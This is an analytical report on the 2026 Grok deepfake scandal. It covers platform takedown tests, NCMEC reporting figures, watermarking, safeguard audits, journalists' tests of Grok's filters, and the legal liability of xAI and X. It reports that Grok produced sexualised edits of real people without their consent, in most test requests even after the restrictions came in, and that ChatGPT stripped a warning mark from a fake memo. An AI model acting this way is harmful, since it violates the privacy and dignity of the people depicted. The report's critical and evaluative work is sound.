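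The best test of X's complaints system, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), predates the surge. The researchers generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures resembled no real person. They posted each picture ten times, from ten new accounts. They then reported the posts as if they were the women pictured, 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement.

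X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright within 25 hours, after about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted them. It removed none of the other 25 posts in three weeks and did not respond to the reports. The five accounts that posted those faced no consequences, although X's policy calls for immediate and permanent suspension of the original poster of such material.

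The 50 reports weren't fully independent, because X handled copyright claims in batches and removed all the posts of one woman within minutes of each other. The posts also averaged only eight views, so X may have given them low priority, although it still acted on the copyright claims. X asks for official identification on its form for non-consensual nudity, and those reports may have suffered because an invented woman has none, but X never wrote back to question anyone's identity. Because the difference was so stark, the most plausible explanation is the one Li and colleagues give, that federal law required X to act on copyright claims and nothing comparable required it to act on the others.

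In preliminary tests, the researchers also found that reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even if the same account had posted both. A victim would have had to find and report every copy herself.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a working complaints system. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. Julie Yukari's fiancé took the picture that users had Grok alter, so she might not have been able to claim copyright. X also passes a copyright complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be a stalker or a violent former partner. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that US copyright takedown law was not designed for victims of intimate image abuse.

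Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the US to remove an intimate image, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the law. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation. The law should make complaints faster, but victims still have to search for the pictures, document them and start again when they reappear on another site.

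The duty to remove identical copies may also not cover cropped or recoloured ones, and the fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images can miss edited versions. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's briefing, it is unclear how hard a platform must look even for identical copies.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment under the new law. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report synthetic intimate images on every one except Apple's App Store. X had a dedicated option. Indicator did not test whether platforms removed the images after a report. The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced* reports that X said it had invested in automation to deal with known images proactively.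 The day after the deadline, the FTC warned a dozen unnamed companies that they appeared not to be complying, according to Orrick.

Other recent research suggests that providing a reporting form is not enough. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 victims, who found reporting hostile, opaque and ineffective. A white paper by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) criticises platforms that hide a reported image from the victim but leave it up for everyone else. The victim may then reasonably believe that the platform has removed it.

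The Berkman Klein Center, which published the lab's comparison of seven platforms, notes that most of the major ones keep a reported image visible while they check the complaint. They could instead hide it at once and restore it if the complaint proves unfounded, but this invites false complaints. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, warned Indicator that the new law already pushes platforms to delete first, and that people could use it against sex workers who consented to their pictures. Her concern is mainly about permanent removal. A wrongly accused user whose image is hidden for a day loses much less than a victim whose image stays up for that day, so temporary hiding seems the better default for sexualised images of real people.

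### Reports to child-protection bodies

US law requires online services to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of these 1.5 million reports, and they contained no information investigators could act on. The reports came from scanning material for training Amazon's models, so the 1.5 million total does not show how many illegal pictures people made with AI. Amazon says in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produces many false positives, and that it knows of no case in which its models generated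 CSAM.

NCMEC sorted most of the remaining reports by type:

| Type of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering existing CSAM with AI tools, without prompts | Over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how users employed it | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading images and typing prompts | Over 30,000 |
| CSAM in AI training data | Over 12,000 |
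| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming in chats | 3,000 |

The 30,000 attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a prompt are the closest match to misuse of an instruction-driven editor, but the figure doesn't show how many succeeded. Misreadings of such totals have lasted for months. Stanford CIS describes how the press and politicians took 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as a flood of AI-made CSAM, although 380,000 of them came from Amazon. The label "Generative AI" on a company's report can mean several different things.

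Individual companies' totals need the same caution. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or picture, and that it also counts supplementary reports. xAI (2026) told the US Senate in a letter that it had sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and had already sent over 127,000 in 2026. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a greater willingness to report. The two companies' similar totals don't mean that their products are equally safe, because they have different numbers of users and may count reports differently.

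A report helps a child only if police can learn from it whom to look for. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, eight companies, including xAI, sent 81 per cent of the reports NCMEC received in 2025, and NCMEC found deficiencies in their reporting. Only 4 per cent of the reports from the dating app Grindr, another of the eight, included a location, down from 35 per cent a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026).

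According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry in April 2026, and NCMEC later wrote that all the companies had significantly improved their reports. Good reports can lead to arrests. Techdirt notes that police have arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases because of X's reports to NCMEC.

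The US has no equivalent duty or central body for adult victims. If a company finds NSII of an adult in its private app, it can ban the user, but usually nobody tells the woman in the picture.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A provenance record is signed information, attached to an image file, about which tool made or edited the image. A watermark is part of the picture itself, either a visible label or a pattern in the pixels that only software can detect. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark.

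These marks can help a victim who has to convince an employer or the police that a picture is fake, as the women in the Australian interviews had to. They can also help the developer. xAI says it now searches social networks for pictures that violate its policies, and an invisible watermark would let it recognise the ones made with its own tools. A developer that has kept its records may then be able to trace a picture to an account.

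But a label doesn't remove the picture or stop people from seeing it. Everyone who saw an image posted by @Grok could tell from the account's name that an AI had made it, but Yukari still felt ashamed and wanted to hide. A label also can't show whether the person in the picture consented.

Marks that identify an image as AI-made are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep the provenance record, a user can crop out a visible label, and one version of ChatGPT removed a warning mark from a fake memo on request. Invisible watermarks survive more changes, but heavy editing can damage them, and many open models don't add them. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a picture is real, and victims could be hurt if people come to assume that it does.

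### Testing for pictures that are illegal to make

Developers normally test a safeguard by requesting what it should block and checking the result. If the safeguard fails a test for CSAM, the tester has made an illegal picture. As Li and colleagues note, possessing or distributing such material is a crime in the US, so saving the result as evidence or sending it to a colleague could be a further offence, and the tester cannot rely on good intentions as a defence.

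Testers can lawfully check parts of the product separately. They can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter blocks a forbidden request. They can also test how well the product detects that a lawful photograph shows a child and, separately, how well it blocks sexualised edits of adults. None of these tests shows what the complete product would do if its first filter failed, so a developer may know least about the most harmful failure.

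In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would allow ministers to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce CSAM. The amendment also covered tests of safeguards against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The plan as announced did not require developers to submit their models for testing. British authorisation wouldn't by itself protect someone who ran the same test in California, where many of the largest developers are based.

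### What an independent audit could measure

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March 2026 that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". X did not give the number of violations before or after, so the commissioner could not tell how many remained. The companies have since agreed to quarterly reports with statistics, in addition to the annual outside audits.

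The most useful figure would be the share of violations in a random sample of finished pictures, reported separately for @Grok, for the chatbot inside X, and for the separate app and website. An overall average could hide a serious problem in one of them. The auditor should choose the sample and its dates, because a company could otherwise pick a week with few violations or leave out the product with the most serious problem.

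Even if an auditor examined 10,000 random pictures and found no violations, the true rate could be as high as 0.03 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a product that makes a million pictures a day would produce 300 violations daily. Auditors of the largest products therefore need much bigger samples, or classifiers whose error rates they have measured themselves.

An audit should also include a fixed set of forbidden and harmless requests, repeated after each update to show whether the filters have become weaker or stricter. The auditor could use the company's records to calculate how many hours passed from the first case of a new kind of misuse to its discovery, and from discovery to containment. For Grok in May and December 2025, these intervals would have been more informative than a list of safeguards.

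Outsiders could test the complaints system without access to the records by posting synthetic pictures of invented people, reporting them and timing the response, as Li and colleagues did. Such tests take up moderators' time, so researchers should keep them small. Li and colleagues needed only 50 posts to expose the problem in 2024.

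## Did the restrictions on Grok work?

The restrictions worked best where the public could see the results. By mid-January 2026, far fewer of the pictures @Grok posted on X showed people in revealing clothing. Grok's private chatbot, app and website kept making sexualised edits of real people after xAI said it had blocked such edits. Outsiders can't tell how much abuse remains, because they can't sample what users make in private.

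### Paid access and the first filter

xAI made two changes to @Grok on 8 January. It required a subscription, which limits who can ask for an edit and makes those people easier to trace. It also added a filter, which limits what anybody can get, whether or not they pay. X justified paid access by traceability. California Insider's *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s xAI* quotes its statement that people who tried to abuse the account could then "be held accountable".

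According to AI Forensics, verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22 per cent of @Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had kept making images at the same rate while everyone else stopped, the total would have fallen by 78 per cent. Genevieve Oh's hourly counts of sexualised images fell by about 80 per cent around the same time. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that limiting access to paying users could alone account for the early drop in volume.

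The share of images showing somebody in minimal attire also fell, from 53 per cent in AI Forensics' sample from the turn of the year to below 10 per cent in its sample from 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics doesn't give the size of the second sample, but chance could hardly explain such a large drop unless the sample was tiny.

Paid access could have caused this second change only if about 10 per cent of subscribers' earlier images had shown minimal attire, compared with about 65 per cent of everyone else's. Nobody has reported a gap that wide, so the filter probably caused much of the change. Interest in such edits may also have been fading, and the bad publicity presumably deterred some users. Because xAI introduced paid access and the filter on the same day, the data can't separate their effects cleanly.

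AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". That criticism is fair for the subscription, but not for everything xAI did to @Grok that week, because AI Forensics' second sample suggests that some safeguard was working.

The subscription requirement did little to make users traceable elsewhere, because X's edit button and Grok's separate app and website remained free. Engadget notes that the website didn't require an account when a reporter for The Verge had Grok undress photographs of himself in February. xAI would have had no payment record for such a user and no account to ban.

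### The block of 14 January

X announced that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that @Grok had blocked such edits since 8 January, and that it extended the block to Grok's other surfaces on 14 January.

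AI Forensics' second sample fits those dates, because the share of revealing pictures on @Grok had already fallen when X made its announcement. But the sample can't show whether the extension worked, because it ended on the day of the extension and covered only @Grok.

Nine Reuters journalists, six men and three women, ran the best test of the extension, using photographs of themselves and one another. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok produced a sexualised picture in response to 45 of their 55 requests (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the journalists had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. Some of the requests may have come before the block took effect on 14 January.

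That excuse doesn't apply to the second round, on 27 and 28 January, when Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67 per cent). Reuters had asked the companies for comment five days earlier, which gave them a chance to tighten the filter, but they did not say whether they had. Reuters couldn't tell whether the rate fell because the product had changed or because of randomness. Even if nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear by chance more than one time in ten. It is safer to conclude that, two weeks after the extension, most requests like these still succeeded.

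Grok failed to comply with 24 of the 98 requests, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave no answer, returned a generic error, or produced a picture of a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Showing a different person protects the person in the photograph, whatever caused the change. An outsider can't tell which of the missing answers and generic errors were caused by the filter and which by ordinary faults.

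CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) describes a smaller test on 26 January, using pictures of one reporter who had agreed to it. Grok made the edits both in the tool for verified users on X and in the free app. The test shows that the block could fail in both places, but not how often, because CBS News doesn't say how many attempts it made.

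According to Grok's reply to CBS News, it treated the edit as fictional because it had not identified the person in the picture. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one points to a plausible gap in the rule Musk had described on 14 January, under which Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans" but not of real ones. If the product treats unrecognised faces as imaginary, the rule protects private people less than celebrities.

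Some officials had responded positively before the CBS News test on 26 January. The British media regulator Ofcom called X's announcement a welcome development, though it kept its investigation open. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok, with Malaysia doing so on 23 January. The European Commission said instead that it would assess the changes carefully, and it opened an investigation into X on the day of the test.

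### Regional blocks

On 14 January, X announced a regional block on pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear. The block covered @Grok and the chatbot inside X, but not the separate app. PBS News Hour reported that week that the app was still generating explicit images.

CBS News ran its test on a device in the UK, and also with the device appearing to be in Belgium and the United States. Grok complied in every case. The regional block might have failed, but X did not name the places it covered. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the block was meant to stop these edits, and X could describe almost any result as consistent with its announcement.

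It found the result harder to reconcile with what xAI told the Canadian commissioner. xAI said it had applied the same measures to every surface and every user on 14 January, in which case a user's location should not have affected the result.

### Paid access to Grok Imagine and the later filters

By 19 March, xAI also required a subscription to use the Imagine tab in the separate app and website, though non-paying users could still make some pictures in the chat tab. The requirement came after The Verge's test and made that kind of anonymous use harder. Nobody has published figures from before and after the change, so its effect on the number of abusive pictures is unknown.

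X told the commissioner that month that its measures had cut violations by about half, a surprisingly small reduction given AI Forensics' samples. In those samples, the share of @Grok's pictures that were revealing fell from 53 to 10 per cent, and @Grok was probably making far fewer pictures as well. If the total number of pictures fell by 78 per cent and the samples are representative, the number of revealing pictures fell by about 96 per cent.

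X may have started measuring later, after violations had peaked. It may not have counted most bikini pictures as violations, in which case their disappearance would barely affect its figure. Or it may have counted only the violations it detected, so that better detection hid some of the improvement. X's statement doesn't give enough detail to tell which of these is true, so it's unclear what "about half" means.

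The filter for requests to alter clothing, one of the later filters that xAI described to the commissioner, was in use by June. Another, which considers a prompt's context, was still in development then, so it can't account for any earlier improvement.

The filters appear to have had some effect. According to IBTimes UK, researchers told WIRED in June that the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced "undress" pictures of real people, and fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums and Reddit had complained about the tighter moderation. Their complaints are useful evidence because people who want such pictures have no reason to make xAI look good, but the complaints don't show how many requests still succeeded.

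WIRED nevertheless found sexualised pictures and videos on Grok's website that month, but some of them may predate the newer filters. The website doesn't show when they were made, although some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier. WIRED was also looking for abuse, so its review gives no estimate of how common abuse was.

Some of these pictures showed women held captive. A filter that looks for removed clothing could miss such degrading scenes, and it would not stop the Nazi and Islamic State propaganda reported in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

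WIRED also tried the problematic prompts on other products. ChatGPT and Meta AI blocked them, while Gemini refused one and complied with another. Claude also refused, but it has no image generator. These results support the view of Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted by IBTimes UK, that xAI had made changes but had not reached the standard of other mainstream tools. The companies did not answer WIRED's questions, but the pictures disappeared soon afterwards. Taking down pictures that a journalist has pointed out is a good response, but it is little evidence of whether the filters would stop new ones.

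Grok undressed the man from The Verge in pictures in February, but refused to remove a woman's dress in the Guardian's test in October. These results don't establish that the restrictions improved, because the February pictures showed a real man and the October picture showed an invented woman. Engadget suggested at the time of the February test that xAI might have protected only women. If so, the protection was far from complete, since about four in five targets in the February and March sample of @Grok's conversations were women.

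The latest evidence comes from Virginia, which sued the companies on 23 November, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reports that the state's investigators got "inconsistent results" shortly before the suit. Presumably Grok granted some requests and refused others, as it had for Reuters in January, but the phrase doesn't show how often it did each. The state also has an interest in the outcome.

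### Why the figures do not form a trend line

| Date in 2026 | Source | Surface | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 January, from 25 December | AI Forensics | @Grok | 20,000 images | 53% showed minimal attire |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | @Grok | Not given | Under 10% showed minimal attire |
| 14–16 January | Reuters, in The Independent | Grok chatbot | 55 requests | 45 granted |
| 26 January | CBS News | Tool on X and free app | One reporter, attempts not counted | Edits made on both |
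| 27–28 January | Reuters, in The Independent | Grok chatbot | 43 requests | 29 granted |
| February | The Verge, in Engadget | App, chatbot on X, website | One reporter | Edits made on all three |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | @Grok | 50,041 conversations with an image | About 3% were NSII |
| March | X, to the commissioner | Described only as "by Grok" | No total | Violations down by about half |
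| June | WIRED, in IBTimes UK | Public links to Grok's website | Hundreds of links | Dozens of sexualised items |

The percentages for abuse, which in date order are 53, under 10, 82, 67 and 3, come from two different sources and don't form a single trend. The 82 and 67 per cent come from journalists deliberately testing the private chatbot, and the lower figures come from @Grok's public posts.

The definitions differ too. A picture of somebody in minimal attire isn't necessarily NSII, so the 53 per cent and 3 per cent figures can't be compared. Only the two AI Forensics samples measure the same thing on the same surface before and after a restriction.

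The studies' rates are hard to compare mainly because they use different denominators. Reuters divided successful requests by attempts, which measures how often the safeguards fail. AI Forensics and Fontana et al. divided by the number of images or image conversations, so their figures also depend on what users ask for.

The share of abusive pictures can fall even if the filter hasn't improved. Suppose users make 1,000 requests, 100 of them for abusive edits, and a filter stops half of those 100. The product returns 950 pictures, of which 50 (5.3 per cent) are abusive. Now suppose most abusive users lose interest, and abusive requests fall to ten while the other 900 continue. The filter still stops half of the abusive requests, so the product returns 905 pictures, of which five (about 0.6 per cent) are abusive. This fall is good for the people in the photographs, but it doesn't show that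 the product would withstand another surge in abusive requests.

### Why the commissioner left the case open

X and xAI rejected the commissioner's conclusions. They said that non-consensual intimate images and CSAM have no place on their services, that they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent such material, and that they acted immediately when they learned of any.

The commissioner accepted in June that the companies now had several layers of safeguards, but recorded the complaint as well founded and unresolved. People could still make and share sexualised deepfakes on X after the January changes. X claimed a reduction by half but gave no total to support this, and xAI supplied no figures to show that its changes had worked on the separate app and website.

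The commissioner also noted the tense the companies used. They had written that the new safeguards "will improve" xAI's ability to detect problems, and that xAI "aims to improve its prevention capability continually over time". These statements are about the future, but the commissioner had asked for proof that the safeguards already worked.

The commissioner was right to insist on this, because the companies had had five months since the surge to sample their own records. But it is a weakness that the findings fault the companies for not showing that their safeguards were "fully mitigating" the problem, since no filter stops every abusive request. Without a stated acceptable failure rate, the two sides could argue indefinitely over whether the companies had done what was reasonable.

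## Who is responsible in law for an unwanted edit?

When a user tags @Grok under a stranger's photograph and asks for a sexualised version, xAI's model makes the picture and X displays it. The law can hold the user, xAI and X responsible at the same time. Much of the legal dispute since January 2026 has been about how much of that responsibility xAI and X can pass to the user.

### The user

In England and Wales, a user commits a crime by creating an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or by asking for one to be created, even if no one else sees it. Parliament voted to create the offence in 2025, and the government brought it into force in early 2026, during the outcry over Grok.

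Since May 2025, the federal Take It Down Act has made it a crime in the US to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Making a fake of an adult without sharing it does not break this law, though it may break a state one.

A law about publishing is hard to apply to @Grok, because the user only types a request and xAI's account posts the picture. Prosecutors would have to argue that the user published it by asking for it in a public thread, knowing the answer would appear there. That reading seems fair, but the British offence of requesting a fake avoids this problem because it covers the request itself.

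Britain and the United States also define an intimate image differently. The British offence covers images of parts of the body covered only by underwear, while the American one requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct. Many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, so a request that could be a crime under British law might not break American federal law.

A 2024 directive on violence against women requires EU countries to make it a crime, by June 2027, to make a sexually explicit fake and then share it publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm. This is a common minimum, and each country decides whether to criminalise making one in private.

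The rules are stricter for images of children. Consent is no defence, and both the US and the UK criminalise making or possessing CSAM, including CSAM made by using AI to alter a photograph of a real child.

Prosecuting users is slow because there are so many of them. The Fontana sample alone contained hundreds of accounts with confirmed NSII. The user, the victim and the company may also be in different countries. Prosecutions can punish the worst offenders and deter some others, but police could not have investigated every account involved in the January surge.

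xAI has also taken one user to court, in the July 2026 suit in which it calls Grok a "neutral tool". Even if xAI proves everything it alleges about him, that won't settle whether its own safeguards were adequate, since a court can find both the user and the manufacturer at fault. Any damages would go to xAI and not to the people in the pictures.

### The developer

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada has given the fullest answer to the argument that the user decides what Grok makes. Canada's private-sector privacy law governs what companies do with personal information, so the commissioner first had to establish that a fake picture counts as personal information. The commissioner found that it does because it appears to be about an identifiable person, even though what it shows is false.

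Companies generally need a person's express consent to use their information if it is sensitive, if the person would not expect the use, or if the use carries a real risk of significant harm. A sexualised deepfake meets all three conditions. The remaining question was who had to obtain the consent.

xAI argued that the "individual user who had entered the prompt" was the one collecting and using the information. X made the same argument about pictures posted by @Grok. Both added that users act for personal or artistic purposes, and that the law therefore did not require the companies to get consent. If this were right, nobody would have had a duty to ask the woman in the photograph. The user would escape it because his purpose was private, and the companies because the purpose was his.

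The commissioner rejected this because the companies themselves take in the photograph and the instruction and process them, as a business, with a tool they built and host. The user's private motive doesn't make the company's processing private. This is the better argument, and it holds even if the user is also at fault.

The consent argument depends on the company receiving the photograph, so it works best against hosted products such as Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It would be hard to use against the developer of an open model that people run on their own computers, because that developer never collects the pictures they edit. The maker of ordinary editing software installed on a laptop is in the same position.

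The finding also didn't force xAI to change anything, and the companies declined to suspend the image tool.

European privacy regulators are examining similar questions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry later that month into whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, had designed the product to protect that data, and had assessed the risks beforehand. The British MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information. Her claim, like the Canadian finding, treats a fabricated picture as information about the person it depicts.

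### What Virginia and Oregon claim

American states have mostly relied on consumer-protection law, which concerns what companies tell their customers. Virginia and Oregon sued separately on 23 November 2026. Popular AI reports that both complaints name SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that formerly used the xAI name. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in either case.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
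|---|---|---|
| Alleged deception | Misstated what safeguards existed and how well the companies enforced them, and hid the risks | Gave misleading safety assurances and failed to disclose known, significant defects |
| Is offering the product itself said to be unlawful? | No | Yes, as an unconscionable trade practice |
| Court order sought | An end to the alleged violations | A permanent injunction |
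| Money sought | Restitution for consumers, return of gains, civil penalties | Return of gains, and penalties to be specified at trial |
| Maximum penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Oregon's extra claim is that supplying Grok with such weak safeguards was unlawful whatever the companies said about it. This matters because, if the only wrong was to promise strong safeguards that didn't exist, xAI could in principle comply by dropping the promise and leaving Grok unchanged. The claim is also closer to what the women in the pictures would complain of, but it is probably harder to prove, since a court would have to decide how good the safeguards should have been.

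The size of any penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. A thousand wilful violations would cost at most $2.5 million in Virginia and $25 million in Oregon. The injunctions could matter more to SpaceX than these sums because they might determine how it has to build the editor.

Consumer law is also an indirect way to help victims. Virginia asks for restitution for consumers, and a woman whose photograph was sexualised by Grok's users may not count as a consumer if she has never had an X account.

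According to Popular AI, X's safety team responded on the day of the suits that both services already ban CSAM and explicit NSII, and that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards. That response could help the companies against the claim that they hid a danger they knew about. It is a weaker answer to Oregon's claim about inadequate safeguards, because so many plain requests succeeded.

Baltimore had used the same kind of law in March 2026. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, before any of these suits.

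### What victims claim

The plaintiffs in the class actions treat Grok more like a dangerous product. They allege that xAI released an image editor without the safeguards a careful developer would have included, and that this harmed people. One plaintiff does not need to show that xAI promised her anything. Ashley St. Clair, who sued in New York on 15 January, and three Tennessee teenagers, who sued in March, all seek to hold xAI responsible for pictures that other people requested.

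Such claims will depend largely on whether xAI took reasonable care. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, it would help the plaintiffs. Vergnolle also mentions accusations that xAI trained its model on CSAM. Training on CSAM would be a separate wrong from failing to block requests, and no court has established that it happened.

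xAI's best defence in these cases is that the user's deliberate act caused the harm. Courts usually give this argument less weight when the company could easily foresee the act. xAI had received public warnings in May and August 2025. A victim whose picture someone made early in 2025 would have a harder case than one from the January surge.

The Tennessee plaintiffs must also show that the app involved used xAI's model to make their images.

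### Does US immunity cover a picture the model made?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". So if a user uploads a defamatory photograph, the person it defames can usually sue only the user.

The same statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When someone uses Grok to undress a person in a photograph, the user supplies the photograph and a written instruction, and xAI's model generates the whole edited image. On an ordinary reading of the definition, xAI has created that image at least in part, so the immunity probably doesn't protect the company.

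The leading test comes from a federal appeals court's 2008 decision about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The court held that a service loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them, so it wasn't immune from a claim of housing discrimination. It kept its immunity for what users wrote in a box where they could write whatever they liked.

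The judges explained that a site keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but not if it deletes the word "not" from a sentence denying that someone is a thief, because that edit makes the sentence defamatory. Brightening a photograph resembles correcting the spelling, while removing the clothes from a person in it resembles deleting the "not".

xAI's strongest reply is in the same decision, which says that providing "neutral tools" does not make a company a co-author of what people do with them. The phrase "neutral tool" in xAI's suit against its user is therefore more than a figure of speech. But the tools the judges had in mind were things like a search box. A search box finds or arranges content that somebody else has written, while an image editor produces something that did not exist before.

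More recent cases also weigh against immunity but don't settle the question. In 2024 another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so the immunity didn't protect them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager to proceed, though that ruling was not based on Section 230. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the immunity, but remarks at a hearing are not binding.

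Section 230 immunity matters less in the state cases. A company's statements about its own safeguards are its own words, so Virginia and Oregon can challenge them without treating xAI or X as the publisher of anyone's picture. Section 230 also provides no defence against federal criminal charges.

X has a better claim to immunity than xAI where users made a picture elsewhere and posted it themselves. X's position is more difficult where the @Grok account posted the picture. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that the account is "in many ways" like any other user account on X. If a court accepted this, X would only be hosting another company's posts. But @Grok differs from an ordinary user account because X built it into its threads, promoted it and belonged to the same corporate group as xAI.

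### Bans on tools for undressing people

The EU has banned such tools since 2 December 2026, and the UK has created offences for making or supplying them. A ban is fairly simple to write for an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photos. It is harder to write for a general-purpose editor that can do the same but mostly makes ordinary edits, such as changing a sky or a sofa.

The EU introduced its ban through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that otherwise largely delayed or simplified duties on AI companies. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's text. The ban covers systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent to that particular image. It also covers systems that generate CSAM.

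A developer breaks the ban if making such pictures is the system's intended purpose. That covers the nudify apps. A general-purpose editor breaks it only if two further conditions are both met:

- The pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, and users can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

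This rule is a sensible way to treat a product like ChatGPT or Grok. It permits an editor that could in theory undress someone, provided that the developer has taken serious steps to prevent that. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such steps. The rule also takes the user's misuse into account, but the developer can't use it as an excuse, because the developer has to plan for any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

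If the rule had been in force in January 2026, Grok would have met the first condition for any explicit pictures that users could repeatedly obtain. It would probably have met the second too, since the companies took eleven days to restrict a tool they knew people were misusing. An editor with strong safeguards that produced such a picture only rarely, for a determined user, would be much less likely to break the ban.

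The text doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. "Reliably" suggests a very low one and "reasonable" suggests some tolerance, so regulators and companies could have the same argument the Canadian commissioner had with xAI. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The most useful addition would be a numerical benchmark, or at least a required test.

The phrase "intimate parts" may leave a bigger gap. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini doesn't obviously show them, and the law exempts changes that don't increase their exposure. On a narrow reading, the ban would not have covered much of what @Grok posted in January, or the edits that removed hijabs or added bruises. The Canadian commissioner's broader term, "sexualized deepfakes", fits the January pictures better but leaves more room for dispute about what is sexual.

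The ban has a separate rule for deployers, who break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The AI Act generally doesn't count people who use a system for private, non-professional ends as deployers, so most individual users will be subject to national criminal law instead.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, victims can complain to them or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The cap is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones, so a nudify service with a turnover of €1 million risks a fine of no more than €70,000. That may be too little to deter a profitable service, though authorities can also force it off the market.

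Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but these sites evidently didn't shut themselves down. The Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep people from reaching such sites. Pressing a few large intermediaries will probably work faster than pursuing dozens of small companies, many of them outside Europe.

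Another duty began on the same day. Jarovsky explains that developers whose generative systems were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must now mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can read. The duty doesn't apply to standard editing that leaves the substance of a picture unchanged. That exception doesn't cover undressing someone, but marking an image doesn't prevent anyone from making it.

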